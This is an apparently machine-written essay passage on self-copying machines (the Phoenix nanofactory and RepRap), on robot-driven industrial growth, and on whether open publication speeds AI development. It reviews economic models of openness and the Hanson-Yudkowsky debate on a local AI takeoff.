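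The first nanofactory would take longer. Engineers would start with one fabricator and build about 60 devices in succession, each with twice the capacity of the last. Phoenix estimated that this would take 250 to 300 production cycles and at least about 40 days, if every design worked the first time. Kaehler had argued that the need to test each new device would prevent a sudden change. Phoenix replied that engineers could do much of the testing in simulations and build a corrected version within hours, so debugging would resemble software work.

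Household wiring would slow the copying. At full speed, the factory would give off about 200 kilowatts of heat, and Phoenix thought it suitable for homes only if it ran more slowly. A ten-kilowatt supply would take 200 hours to deliver the 2,000 kilowatt-hours needed for one copy. The doubling time for the same design would rise from about half a day to more than eight days.

Phoenix also left open the cost of the raw chemicals, which depends on a fabricator that nobody has fully designed. An engineering critique on the personal blog selenite0 accepts that the basic design could work but argues that it would need a lot of supporting infrastructure and could not copy itself as fast as Phoenix claimed.

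If Phoenix was right about the machine, open designs would matter a great deal. He estimated that the complete design would fit in about 100 gigabytes, or a terabyte at worst, and that engineers could finish it before the first fabricator existed. He also expected that if the raw material was cheap, design work and licence fees might make up most of a product's price. Free designs would remove much of that cost. They would also let anyone who obtained a fabricator and the right chemicals start the 40-day process, though Phoenix doesn't discuss this.

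### Molecular manufacturing in 2026

No laboratory has publicly demonstrated the fabricator that Phoenix assumed. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Adam Marblestone and Dr. Eric Drexler* (2016) discusses a much simpler first step, a molecular 3D printer that would position building blocks of a few hundred atoms each. It would prove the principle but might not make anything of wide economic use. Marblestone, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought substantial progress would take several laboratories about five years and $50 million. Drexler estimated that an effective prototype would cost $10 million to $20 million a year for three to five years.

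Drexler was pessimistic about a more direct route, in which researchers use the tip of a scanning probe microscope to carry out one reaction at a time. The reactions were difficult, unreliable and irreversible, so a single mistake could ruin the object. The control equipment was also too large for many tips to work in parallel. He had not seen a credible plan for making a three-dimensional machine this way.

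Earlier forecasts were more hopeful. *All About Bootstrapping* (Rawstern, 2003), an interview with Phoenix, opens by predicting that a nanofactory would probably arrive within the lifetimes of "today's 50-somethings", who are now in their seventies and early eighties. In 2015, Drexler and Phoenix told GiveWell that a form of the technology powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade if funders invested heavily and researchers agreed on a route. That decade has passed without a nanofactory, and the Nanofactory Collaboration now describes its long-term goal in the past tense.

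Phoenix's doubling time of a few hours therefore applies only after a breakthrough whose timing nobody can predict. It might not come as a surprise, though. The specialists GiveWell interviewed thought people following the field closely would see dangerous capabilities coming, unless a government developed them in secret.

### RepRap, a printer that prints printer parts

RepRap, a 3D printer, is the best real-world test of an open, self-copying machine. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, began developing it in 2004. In *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper*, he described his goal as a "universal constructor", a general-purpose manufacturing machine that can also reproduce itself. The mathematician John von Neumann had studied the idea in the mid-20th century.

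Bowyer designed the printer to rely on people to reproduce. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011), a paper he co-wrote, compares it to a flower that relies on insects to reproduce and rewards them with nectar. The printer would make a kit of parts for another printer, and a person would assemble the kit. In return, that person would get a machine that could also make household goods.

The comparison with flowers also explains why the design was free. A flower's genes are copied without payment, and charging for copies of the design would have limited its spread. Bowyer's team therefore published everything a builder needed under the GNU General Public License, so that improved versions would stay open too.

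The team chose a process that lays down melted plastic filament in layers. They rejected methods that used lasers or inkjet heads because a RepRap would be unlikely to make those parts, and they required everything else to be cheap and easy to buy. The first production model, Darwin, dates from May 2007. It had a frame of threaded steel rods, a fibreboard base, and a power supply that could come from an old computer. Builders also had to buy the motors and electronics. No RepRap yet existed to print Darwin's plastic parts, so the team made them on a commercial printer from the American company Stratasys.

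Estimates of how much of itself the printer could make depend on what people count. The RepRap project's website gives 70%. *The Viability of Open Design*, Erik de Bruijn's summary of his 2010 thesis at Tilburg University, gives almost 90%, but only of the "really important mechanical parts", which leaves out the heated nozzle and the main circuit boards. *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, a Bath thesis by Sells (2009), treats 94% as the level at which the printer would count as a self-copying machine with human help. Sells thought a RepRap was unlikely to make its own motors, heating element, cables and some of its electronics until the far future.

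### How fast did RepRap grow?

The total number of RepRap printers was unknown because nobody kept a register and, as TechRadar's *The 3D printers that print themselves* pointed out, any owner could make another. De Bruijn wrote that the number doubled every six months and thought RepRap could overtake the established 3D printing industry.

Other estimates suggest slower growth. Jones and colleagues estimated a total of about 2,500 machines after a year and a half in an early draft, and about 4,500 after two and a half years in the published version. These totals imply that the population grew by 80% in a year, a doubling time of about 14 months. If it had doubled every six months, it would have reached 10,000. Both totals are rough, and the *D3D Thesis*, a later study of open-source printers, calls the second conservative.

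The same work reports the Czech developer Josef Prusa's estimate that 70,000 to 80,000 printers based on his RepRap design existed in 2014. Growth from 4,500 to 75,000 in four years is about one doubling a year, or somewhat faster if we count RepRaps of other designs. A six-month doubling time would have produced more than a million printers.

The growth also doesn't look like machines copying themselves at a steady rate. The population had to double about every seven weeks to go from one machine to 2,500 in 18 months, but it did not double even once in the following year. A printer can make parts as quickly in its third year as in its first, so the limit was probably the number of people who wanted a RepRap and had the patience to build one.

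Few owners seem to have used their printers to make more printers. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), written by a member of the RepRap community, puts the share at "an infinitesimal percentage". Buying a factory-made printer cost much less than printing the parts for one and buying the rest. The estimate is one participant's impression, not a survey result, but de Bruijn's career is consistent with it. He co-founded the printer company Ultimaker in 2011, and within three years it had four production lines and a warehouse with pallets of finished machines, according to Tilburg University.

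### Open designs, an expired patent and ordinary factories

RepRap used a printing process that Scott Crump of Stratasys had applied to patent in the US in 1989. The patent expired in October 2009. Commercial printers using the process had typically cost more than $10,000. Within a few years of the expiry, many companies were selling them for under $1,000, and factory-made models now cost as little as $200. People often credit the expiry with this fall in price.

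The timing suggests that the open design mattered too. MakerBot, co-founded by a RepRap contributor, began selling a kit for under $1,000 in spring 2009, about six months before the patent expired. If the two RepRap totals start from the same date, the first 2,500 machines also came before the expiry or very close to it. That is about 140 a month, compared with about 170 a month in the following year. The patent evidently did not stop hobbyists and small kit makers. It was probably a greater obstacle to large companies, which had more to lose in a lawsuit.

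Stereolithography printers, which harden liquid resin with light, offer a comparison. Charles Hull's founding patent on them expired in 2004, but cheap desktop versions did not reach a wide market until about 2012, when Formlabs launched one. That suggests an expired patent is not enough if nobody has a cheap design ready. The comparison is rough, though, because resin printers needed more expensive optical parts, and Hull's company, 3D Systems, still held later patents and sued Formlabs over one of them.

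The open project clearly sped up design. RepRap's first mechanism for feeding plastic into the nozzle used four pairs of wheels and was heavy and complicated. Vik Olliver, a contributor in New Zealand, replaced it with a screw that had only one moving part. The flexible drive in later versions of the screw mechanism tended to wear out after about 50 hours, but when the team changed to a harder plastic, they could return to a much simpler wheel. Olliver was also testing a plant-based plastic for environmental reasons, and it solved the problem of large parts curling as they cooled. Chris Palmer, in England, replaced the plastic insulation behind the hot nozzle with a steel tube cooled by a small fan, and this design proved very reliable.

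De Bruijn surveyed 386 members of the community and estimated that they were doing as much work as 145 to 182 full-time employees. They modified the hardware more often than the software. But his respondents had chosen to join an open project, so the survey cannot show how many would have worked on printers without the project.

Open electronics also helped. *How open hardware drives digital fabrication tools such as the 3D printer* notes that a critical RepRap component was derived from the open Arduino board.

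Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed. Most plausibly, open designs produced a cheap printer and its first few thousand users, the expired patent made it safer for larger companies to enter the market, and ordinary factories then built most of the machines and caused much of the later fall in price. Self-copying contributed little. RepRap is therefore good evidence that openness can bring many new manufacturers into a field, but weak evidence that a self-copying machine will spread by copying itself.

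### Robots that build robots

RepRap needed people to assemble each machine and suppliers to provide its motors. Robots that could do all physical work might remove both limits, because they could assemble the machines and run the motor factories. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from the AI research organisation Forethought, examines how quickly an economy with such robots could grow. Davidson and Hadshar, who wrote it, describe their methods as rough and divide the process into three stages.

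In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a camera and receive constant advice, while the AI reorganises the whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers could become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers could double as people left office jobs. Together, these changes might raise physical output about tenfold. The gain would happen only once, since there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

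Robots replace human workers in the second stage. A single robot probably couldn't build another. Whole networks of factories would make parts for machines that made other machines, until the network could reproduce everything in it. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. With current physical technology and plenty of capable AI, Davidson and Hadshar expect a doubling time of around one year, although one passage of the note says "a few years". They reach the figure in two ways:

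- **Factories.** American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the worth of their buildings and equipment. If all of that went into new factories, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
- **Robots.** A humanoid robot that worked day and night could do work worth about $240,000 a year and might cost $100,000 to build, so it could pay for itself in five months. The need to build new factories raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheaper AI labour lowers it again to about a year.

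Binder's calculation from industry tables also gave about a year, but his result is not fully independent support, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the factory method.

The simple formula holds the doubling time *d* constant, but it would shrink as production grows, because manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they produce more. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. The figure for the US economy as a whole is three. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each, the stock grows 512-fold in five and a quarter years, compared with nine years at a constant rate.

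The last stage is nanotechnology, which they include because smaller machines can generally copy themselves faster. As a guide to the maximum speed, they use animals with brains, since these may be capable of sophisticated behaviour, although they note that fruit flies might not be able to follow arbitrary instructions from an AI. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they conclude that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. The animals show that something complex can reproduce that fast, but machines that sustained an industrial economy would also have to build power stations and chip factories, which these animals cannot do.

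Energy sets the final limit in this analysis. If 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth powered humanoid robots, and each used as much energy as a human body, there could be about 100 trillion of them. Manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 by 2025, so the number could grow a billionfold, or double about thirty times.

Construction would slow growth much earlier. A new factory usually takes one to two years to build, and building one much faster costs more. Davidson and Hadshar warn that a single type of equipment could limit overall growth if its cost fell more slowly than that of other equipment. They doubt that raw materials would be a lasting obstacle, since past economies found substitutes or dug new mines. But those economies grew by a few per cent a year. An economy that doubled every year would need new mines much sooner, so the precedent is weaker evidence than they suggest.

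Davidson and Hadshar think that if growth were fast, a country with a lead in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow all the others combined.

### What open designs can speed up

Davidson and Hadshar don't discuss openness, but their figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. A company whose robots build more robots could make them multiply faster by learning from other companies' improvements, but not by publishing its own design, which it already has. Suppose ten companies of equal size each learn only from their own production, and costs halve with every three doublings of cumulative production. If they shared everything they learned, each would have ten times as much experience to draw on, so its costs would fall by slightly more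 than half and its robots would multiply about twice as fast.

This is close to an upper limit, because companies already learn from each other through suppliers, former employees and competitors' products, and some knowledge of how to run a factory is hard to write down. But RepRap shows that the effect can be real, since contributors in several countries improved one another's parts.

Open designs can also increase the number of manufacturers. A newcomer can use them to skip years of research and begin production as soon as it has the equipment. This would spread a takeoff more widely if the equipment were easy to buy. If a few companies controlled the equipment, they could decide which newcomers got it, even if the designs were open to everyone.

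Publishing a design does little to increase the supply of copper, electricity or precision parts. Better designs can reduce how much of each a machine needs, and a free design for a solar panel may help someone build a power supply sooner. But people or machines still have to mine the copper, install the panels and make the bearings, motors and chips. Once good designs were common, this work would limit the speed of an industrial takeoff.

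How much an open design matters therefore depends on how much of itself the machine can make. A RepRap owner with the complete plans still had to buy motors, and a robot company would need access to a network of factories. The owner of a nanofactory that worked as Phoenix described would need only electricity and simple chemicals.

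## Does openness speed up AI development?

When an AI company publishes a new method, its competitors can start using it at once, so openness speeds up developers who are behind. It is less clear whether openness also speeds up the leading developers, which would bring a takeoff closer. A leader that publishes may get useful ideas from people who build on its work, but it may also earn less from each discovery and invest less in the next one.

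*The Open Source Singularity* (2005), an early blog post on this question, compares open-source and proprietary development. Anyone can improve an open-source program, but the owners of proprietary software can charge for it, so they can afford to put more work into it. The post suggests that the freedom to improve software will matter more than money in the long run, because better tools make each further improvement cheaper. This was half right, since reaching a given level of ability has become far cheaper, but leading companies have used the savings to train much larger models, which cost more than ever.

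### How published methods reach other developers

Bostrom considers the short-term effect fairly straightforward, since a developer that releases its code and algorithms lets more people use existing techniques sooner. In 2017, he expected the gain to be small because researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already published much of their work.

Leading companies have since become more secretive, which makes an open release more valuable to everyone else. Meta's Llama was the first major example. Björkegren (2026) recounts in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that Meta announced the model in February 2023 and offered its weights only to approved researchers and officials. Somebody leaked the weights a week later, and in July Meta let anyone download the model's successor, Llama 2. Developers soon made many variants of both. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) finds that language-model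 researchers contributed significantly more to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, after the first Llama came out. Those contributions are only a rough measure of research, though, and the release came three months after ChatGPT, when interest in language models was growing anyway.

Ideas are easier to trace when a company publishes its methods as well as its weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does. In 2024 DeepSeek described two methods that its competitors later used:

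- **Multi-head latent attention** compresses the information that a model stores about the text it has already read, so that each running copy needs less memory. Moonshot AI used it in Kimi K2, whose overall design closely follows that of DeepSeek's V3 model.
- **Group relative policy optimisation** is a cheaper way to train a model by trial and error. The model answers the same question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. Older methods needed a second model to estimate how good each answer was likely to be. Alibaba used the new method to train Qwen3.

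Both cases involve developers that trail the leaders and publish technical reports. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use the same methods in their closed models, so reuse could be common among the leaders.

Followers would also have learned some of this without publication. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a recurring cycle in which one company makes an advance and others work out what it did and reproduce it. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and kept the training method secret. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Publishing a method that others would have worked out anyway saves them only the time they would have needed to do so. How far behind followers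 are now depends on much more than publication.

Open models might also persuade new actors to compete. A commenter in the online discussion *How do open AI models affect incentive to race* imagines a government that thinks it is too far behind to catch up and spends its money elsewhere. An open model then brings its researchers close to the leading edge, and the government decides that AI research is worth funding. The commenter expects open models to have the opposite effect on companies, because getting ahead becomes less profitable.

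### Who would pay for new discoveries?

The argument about profit goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's work in the 1940s. If competitors can copy a discovery immediately, they will push its price down to the cost of production, and the company that paid for the research can't recover what it spent. Copying lets people get more use out of existing discoveries but gives companies less reason to make new ones.

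Bostrom describes several reasons why companies would still do research even if they had to share the results. One is that original research keeps a company's staff up to date and able to understand what others publish, an ability economists call *absorptive capacity*. Moonshot could hardly have built Kimi K2 from DeepSeek's papers if its own engineers had never trained a large model.

The inventor also has a head start, since copying an idea takes time and effort even with full instructions. Even a short period of exclusive knowledge can be valuable. For example, Nvidia's shares fell sharply on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. An investor who had understood the model's importance before everyone else could have profited from the fall.

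Companies can also make money from a *complementary asset*, which is something that the discovery makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach ore it already owns, and so benefits even if every other mine copies the technique. In AI, Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models and sells the chips that people need to run them.

Finally, researchers want to publish because it builds their reputation and shows future employers their ability. Bostrom thinks this matters most to the best young researchers, who have the most to gain. Companies that want to hire them therefore have a selfish reason to allow publication. *Openness norms in AGI development* suggests that this reason may weaken as AI becomes more powerful. Scientists can earn credit for each step they publish, but an AI company earns most of its money from the last few steps, when it has a system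 to sell.

Bostrom accepts that research spending could still fall if companies lost all their monopoly profits. The remaining incentives also seem to suit some kinds of research better than others. Researchers might publish a new algorithm to build their reputations, but that incentive won't pay for a huge training run. A company with a complementary asset might pay for one, as Nvidia and Meta have done, but only as long as the asset earns enough.

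### One open laboratory and a rule for all

Bostrom distinguishes a single laboratory's decision to be open from a rule that pushes every developer towards openness. Suppose one laboratory gives up some income by publishing its research out of altruism. Bostrom assumes that it would otherwise have spent this money on something that had no effect on technological progress, so its research continues as before. Other companies can still profit from keeping their own discoveries secret, and they can now build on the laboratory's work. He therefore thinks that this voluntary openness would probably speed up AI, especially if the laboratory works on theory or better research methods instead of a product that competes with commercial ones.

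A law, regulation or strong professional norm requiring openness would affect every company's profits at once. It would also bring larger benefits, because all the laboratories could learn from each other, avoid repeating experiments and stop negotiating over patents. Bostrom couldn't tell whether these benefits would outweigh a fall in investment, so he considered the effect on speed ambiguous. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, respondents thought the field should encourage but not require people to share code, training data and trained models.

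Some laws encourage openness without requiring it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts open models from some of its requirements. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) represents this kind of rule as a minimum level of openness that a model must reach to count as open, with each developer choosing how open to make its model. Some developers might release just enough to qualify, which would help other researchers less than full publication.

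Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a more definite conclusion about the most extreme rule, under which every laboratory publishes every finding about AI capability immediately. In this economic model, such a rule slows the leading edge. The reason has little to do with research budgets. The laboratories are competing for a commercial prize while sharing a risk of catastrophe, and each one would accept a delay if it removed enough of the danger. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk in each month. When laboratories work in secret, one more month of delay has to reduce that total by at least

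*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

before a laboratory will accept it. *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future income, *κ* is the strength of the advantage from arriving early, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan's main scenario has three laboratories, with *r* = 0.0025, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, which gives a threshold of about 0.083.

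Complete openness would remove most of this incentive to rush. All the laboratories would work from the same body of knowledge, so none could win the prize by moving faster. Each laboratory's research would also advance all the others, so it would have to count all the danger it added instead of only a third. The threshold would fall to *r*, or 0.0025, and the laboratories would accept much more delay. In the scenario, a takeoff that lasts 18 months in a secret race would last 69 months under complete openness.

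Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, not an estimate, and notes that real openness falls short because companies publish late, keep some research private, and face foreign rivals who can read what they publish without following the rule. The result also depends on delay making AI safer. If laboratories learned nothing about safety in the extra months, those in Gan's main scenario would not slow down at all. The model leaves out the cost of contributing research, so it can't show whether companies would keep funding it. It is most useful for showing that a complete and immediate sharing rule could have a very different effect from the partial openness that exists now.

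### Free products that replace paid research

*Growth Effects of Non Proprietary Innovation* (Saint-Paul, 2002) offers a counter-example to Bostrom's favourable view of voluntary openness. It shows how inventors who give their work away could slow long-run growth, even when no one forces companies to share.

In Saint-Paul's model, companies invent products and sell each one for more than it costs to make. Philanthropists also invent products but let anyone make them, so competition brings the price down to the cost of production. Every new product, free or proprietary, makes later inventions cheaper. The philanthropists don't take workers away from the companies, so their inventions seem to bring only benefits.

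The trouble is that people buy more of what is cheap. In the model, if companies charge a 50% markup, consumers spend 2.25 times as much on each free design as on each proprietary one. That money would otherwise have gone partly to the companies. Their profits fall, and they invent less. Growth always rises at first, but the proprietary inventions that companies no longer make can eventually outnumber the free ones. When there are only a few philanthropists, they can raise long-run growth only if

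*μ* + *μ*^(−*μ*/(*μ* − 1)) > 2

where *μ* is a company's price divided by its production cost. With a 50% markup, *μ* is 1.5 and the left side is about 1.8, so growth falls. With an 80% markup the left side is about 2.07, and growth may rise. Saint-Paul puts the dividing line at a markup of roughly 70%.

In his numerical example, the economy grows by 1% a year without free inventions. By his formula, one philanthropist for every thousand other workers would lower growth by about 0.04 percentage points. He adds that the loss would be greater if philanthropists gave up other productive work, made products that suited customers less well, or copied products that companies already sold.

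Open-weight models compete with closed ones for customers. Björkegren cites two studies that found they cost 70–90% less than closed models of similar ability. But Saint-Paul's result doesn't necessarily apply to AI. A company whose running costs are half its price has a markup of 100%, which is above his dividing line. The free inventions he considers are also finished products. A published training method doesn't directly take customers from anyone, and a closed company can use it to improve what it sells. Saint-Paul's argument therefore applies better to free models than to free research, which matches Bostrom's distinction between products and methods.

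So far, competition from open models has not stopped the leading companies from earning money. Cloutier and colleagues write that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since it made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025. Open models improved quickly in the same period, and we can't know how much more Anthropic would have earned without them. Cloutier and colleagues also report a widespread fear that cheap open models will eventually leave the leaders with very thin profits. If that happened, the leaders would find it harder to pay for the next advance, and Saint-Paul's mechanism could become important.

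### When does a laboratory gain by sharing?

Bostrom and Saint-Paul ask what happens after somebody decides to be open. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, ask who would make that decision during a race. Each player in their model is a company or country, which chooses a level of openness *a* between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open). Player *i* then ends up at the position

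*μᵢ* = *dᵢ* + *δᵢaᵢ* + Σ *Δⱼᵢaⱼ*

Here *μ* means scientific progress, not a price. The first term, *dᵢ*, is where the player would be through its own work alone. The second is what it gains by opening its model, for instance when outsiders fix errors or talented people apply for jobs. The last term adds up what it learns from every other player *j* that opens its model. Players care about how far ahead of or behind their best rival they are, not about their absolute position. A player should therefore open its model if doing so would move it forward more than it would move its best rival forward.

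As an invented example, suppose a leader is at 100 points and a follower at 80, and either would gain 5 points by opening. The leader's release would also give the follower 12 points, shrinking the lead from 20 to 13, so the leader stays closed. The follower's release would give the leader perhaps only 1 point, cutting the follower's deficit from 20 to 16, so the follower opens.

A third company can change the leader's decision. Suppose another company is at 95 and would gain only 3 points from the leader's release. If the leader open-sourced its work, it would reach 105 and its nearest rival 98, so its lead would grow from 5 to 7. The distant follower would still gain 12 points, but it would reach only 92, so the leader could ignore it.

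The general prediction is that developers who are behind have more reason to open their models. That fits Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which released their models' weights while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their best models closed. *Open Sourcing GPTs*, which models companies' profits, similarly finds that a company is less likely to open an AI model that is far better than the best open one. It also finds that very small and very large companies are less likely to open their models.

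Mladenovic and colleagues also consider the total progress of all players. Their formula implies that this total is highest when everyone opens, provided that every release helps at least one player and harms nobody's research. A leader that stayed closed to protect its position would then slow the whole field. (They give a looser condition, under which private choices could maximise total progress even if some players stayed closed, but this condition does not follow from their formula.) The conclusion depends on treating *dᵢ* as fixed. If openness reduced the money available for a player's own research, *dᵢ* would fall, and sharing could lower the total. The model therefore helps to explain who shares, but it does not resolve Schumpeter's objection.

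### What leading companies keep secret

If the leader has the least reason to share, the newest ideas are the most likely to stay secret. OpenAI's history follows this pattern. When founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish. It released GPT-1 openly and GPT-2 in stages, but kept the weights of GPT-3 and its main later models private. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Björkegren notes that some observers doubted the safety explanation because the secrecy began around the time the models became worth money.

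Google researchers published the basic design behind today's language models in 2017. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun withholding strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. A delay like this preserves the company's head start but still lets competitors learn the idea eventually.

Leading developers can still learn from followers' open work. A closed company can read everything DeepSeek publishes without revealing anything in return. Open work by followers may therefore speed up the leaders a little, though it probably helps other followers more, because they have more left to learn.

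Competition from open models could also push leading developers to work faster. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a new model every 51 days on average since coding agents became reliable, compared with every 120 days before that. Open models were also catching up more quickly then, but that doesn't show they caused the faster releases. OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing with each other, and each release may now contain a smaller improvement.

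Bostrom expected a small increase in openness to have no more than a "modest influence" on the speed of AI development. That still seems reasonable for the leading developers, given how much they now withhold. The effect on followers is probably larger. DeepSeek's competitors built major models around its methods, which saved each of them the time needed to find an alternative.

### What bond markets might reveal

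Investors' reactions to new models offer a different kind of evidence. If people expect to be much richer in the future, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract their money. The same applies if people think they may not survive to spend their savings. In theory, long-term interest rates should rise when investors start to believe that AI will bring very fast growth or a catastrophe.

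An earlier study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had found the opposite. Yields (the annual return buyers earn) on long-term US government bonds fell around the release of major AI models, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren added open-weight models and studied 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 24 closed and 23 open. He measured how yields moved from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after, and adjusted for the general trend and for releases that came close together.

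Yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. The table gives the changes for 30-year bonds in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least that large if the releases had no effect.

| 30-year US government bonds | Closed releases | Open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bonds | Down 13–18 | Up 11–15 | 27–30 |
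| p-value | 0.01 or less | 0.04–0.08 | Less than 0.01 |
| Inflation-protected bonds | Down 7–10 | Up 7–9 | 15–18 |
| p-value | 0.03–0.16 | 0.08–0.19 | 0.01–0.04 |

The difference between open and closed releases is the most reliable result. The rise around open releases is less certain, and when Björkegren used only releases from 2023 and 2024, he could not distinguish it from zero. His checks also suggest that the usual margins of error are slightly too narrow. When he combined all 47 releases, the effects of open and closed releases largely cancelled out.

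Open models tend to be weaker, and more of them come from China, so Björkegren tested whether these factors might explain the difference. He found no consistent difference between strong and weak models, between those near the leading edge and those further behind, or between Chinese and other open models. But forty-seven releases are a small sample for so many comparisons, and he could have missed a real difference.

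Even if open releases raise yields, the reason is unclear. Investors might expect open models to bring faster growth, or they might consider them more dangerous, and either belief could raise yields. Yields might also rise because open models encourage many companies to borrow for their own AI projects. Part of the change reflects inflation, since the effect is smaller for inflation-protected bonds. The method also assumes that companies don't tend to release models when other economic news is moving the market.

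None of these explanations directly concerns the speed of AI research, but one of Björkegren's comparisons comes closer. On the prediction website Metaculus, forecasts of when the first general AI system will arrive moved by similar amounts around open and closed releases. Forecasters evidently did not treat an open release as a special sign that such a system was near. But the forecast and bond-yield data cover only the weeks around a release, and other developers may take months to build a published method into a new model.

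## Would sharing stop one AI project from pulling far ahead?

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one AI project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, and called this "foom". Hanson also thought growth could become much faster, but expected this to happen across a whole economy of companies that learned from each other. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments.

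Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much of a project's progress would come from outside it. Suppose a project makes 100 units of progress a year, 90 from ideas it picks up elsewhere and 10 from its own work. If it finds a way to make its own research 50% more productive, it makes 105 units, which hardly changes its position. Now suppose only 10 units come from elsewhere and 90 from its own work. The same discovery takes the project to 145 units, and it can use the extra progress to improve its research further. Hanson thought AI developers would go on needing each other's work. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would gain more from changing itself than from anything it could borrow.

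### The company that keeps its tools secret

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that help improve one another. It keeps nearly all the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for thinking, then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with video conferencing and an early version of web-style links. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more brilliant ideas would have changed this. He argued that most tools also need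 thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky argued instead that Engelbart's tools did not help his engineers build the next round of tools much faster, and that Engelbart still depended on other companies for his chips. The case doesn't settle the dispute, since both explanations predict that Engelbart would fail.

Hanson also listed factors that affect how far ahead the winner of a technological race finishes. The gap shrinks if competitors leak information, share standards or need supplies from each other. It grows if success depends on a few crucial design choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. He thought gaps had become smaller over time, mainly because information leaked more easily. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry left many winners.

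Yudkowsky agreed with everything on the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought recursivity and the way each win helps a competitor win again explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

### An AI that improves the researcher

Scientists know far more than the first farmers did, but their brains are much the same. Yudkowsky argued that AI would be different because a program that understood its own design could rewrite it, and the improved program could do the next rewrite better.

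He compared this to pushing a wheelbarrow. A labourer who starts one metre along a path and pushes it at one metre per second will be at the 11-metre mark after ten seconds. If the wheelbarrow's speed in metres per second instead always equals its distance along the path in metres, it will be about 22 kilometres along the path after ten seconds.

Yudkowsky did not think self-improvement would always lead to this kind of growth, because a weak AI might change itself a little and then get stuck. He expected the fastest acceleration to begin when an AI could do AI research about as well as the people who built it. Cunningham and colleagues later expressed the general idea of a threshold as a formula, but Yudkowsky doubted that mathematics could predict the course of a fast takeoff.

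Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was relying on a new and untested theory, while economists had spent decades studying which kinds of innovation make growth faster. He also argued that if changes to the mind itself matter most, the arrival of humans should have increased growth far more than farming or industry did, but he estimated that all three increases were of similar size. This is modest evidence against the theory, since estimates of growth before farming are necessarily rough.

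### Could AIs use each other's discoveries?

Yudkowsky gave a technical reason to expect improvements to stay inside one project. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it. What each then learns about apples will depend on its own concept, so neither can simply copy the other's knowledge. He thought the problem would be worse for AIs with different designs, and that an AI could change its own code much more easily than it could adapt the change for somebody else's system.

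If Yudkowsky was right, openness would do little to prevent a local takeoff. Even if a project published everything it learned, its discoveries would be of little use to anyone with a different kind of AI. He pointed out that AI developers in 2008 sometimes shared raw data but almost never reused what another program had learned.

Hanson replied in a post called "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies usually start in many incompatible forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, before people settle on a common one. Researchers with grand visions might ignore compatibility, but commercial developers work hard to follow standards and reuse each other's software. Developers who insist on starting from scratch rarely beat established groups that share their improvements.

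Hanson also thought that an AI would need a vast amount of knowledge, which no small project could create alone. He admired Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense facts in a form that many programs could use. He called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence.

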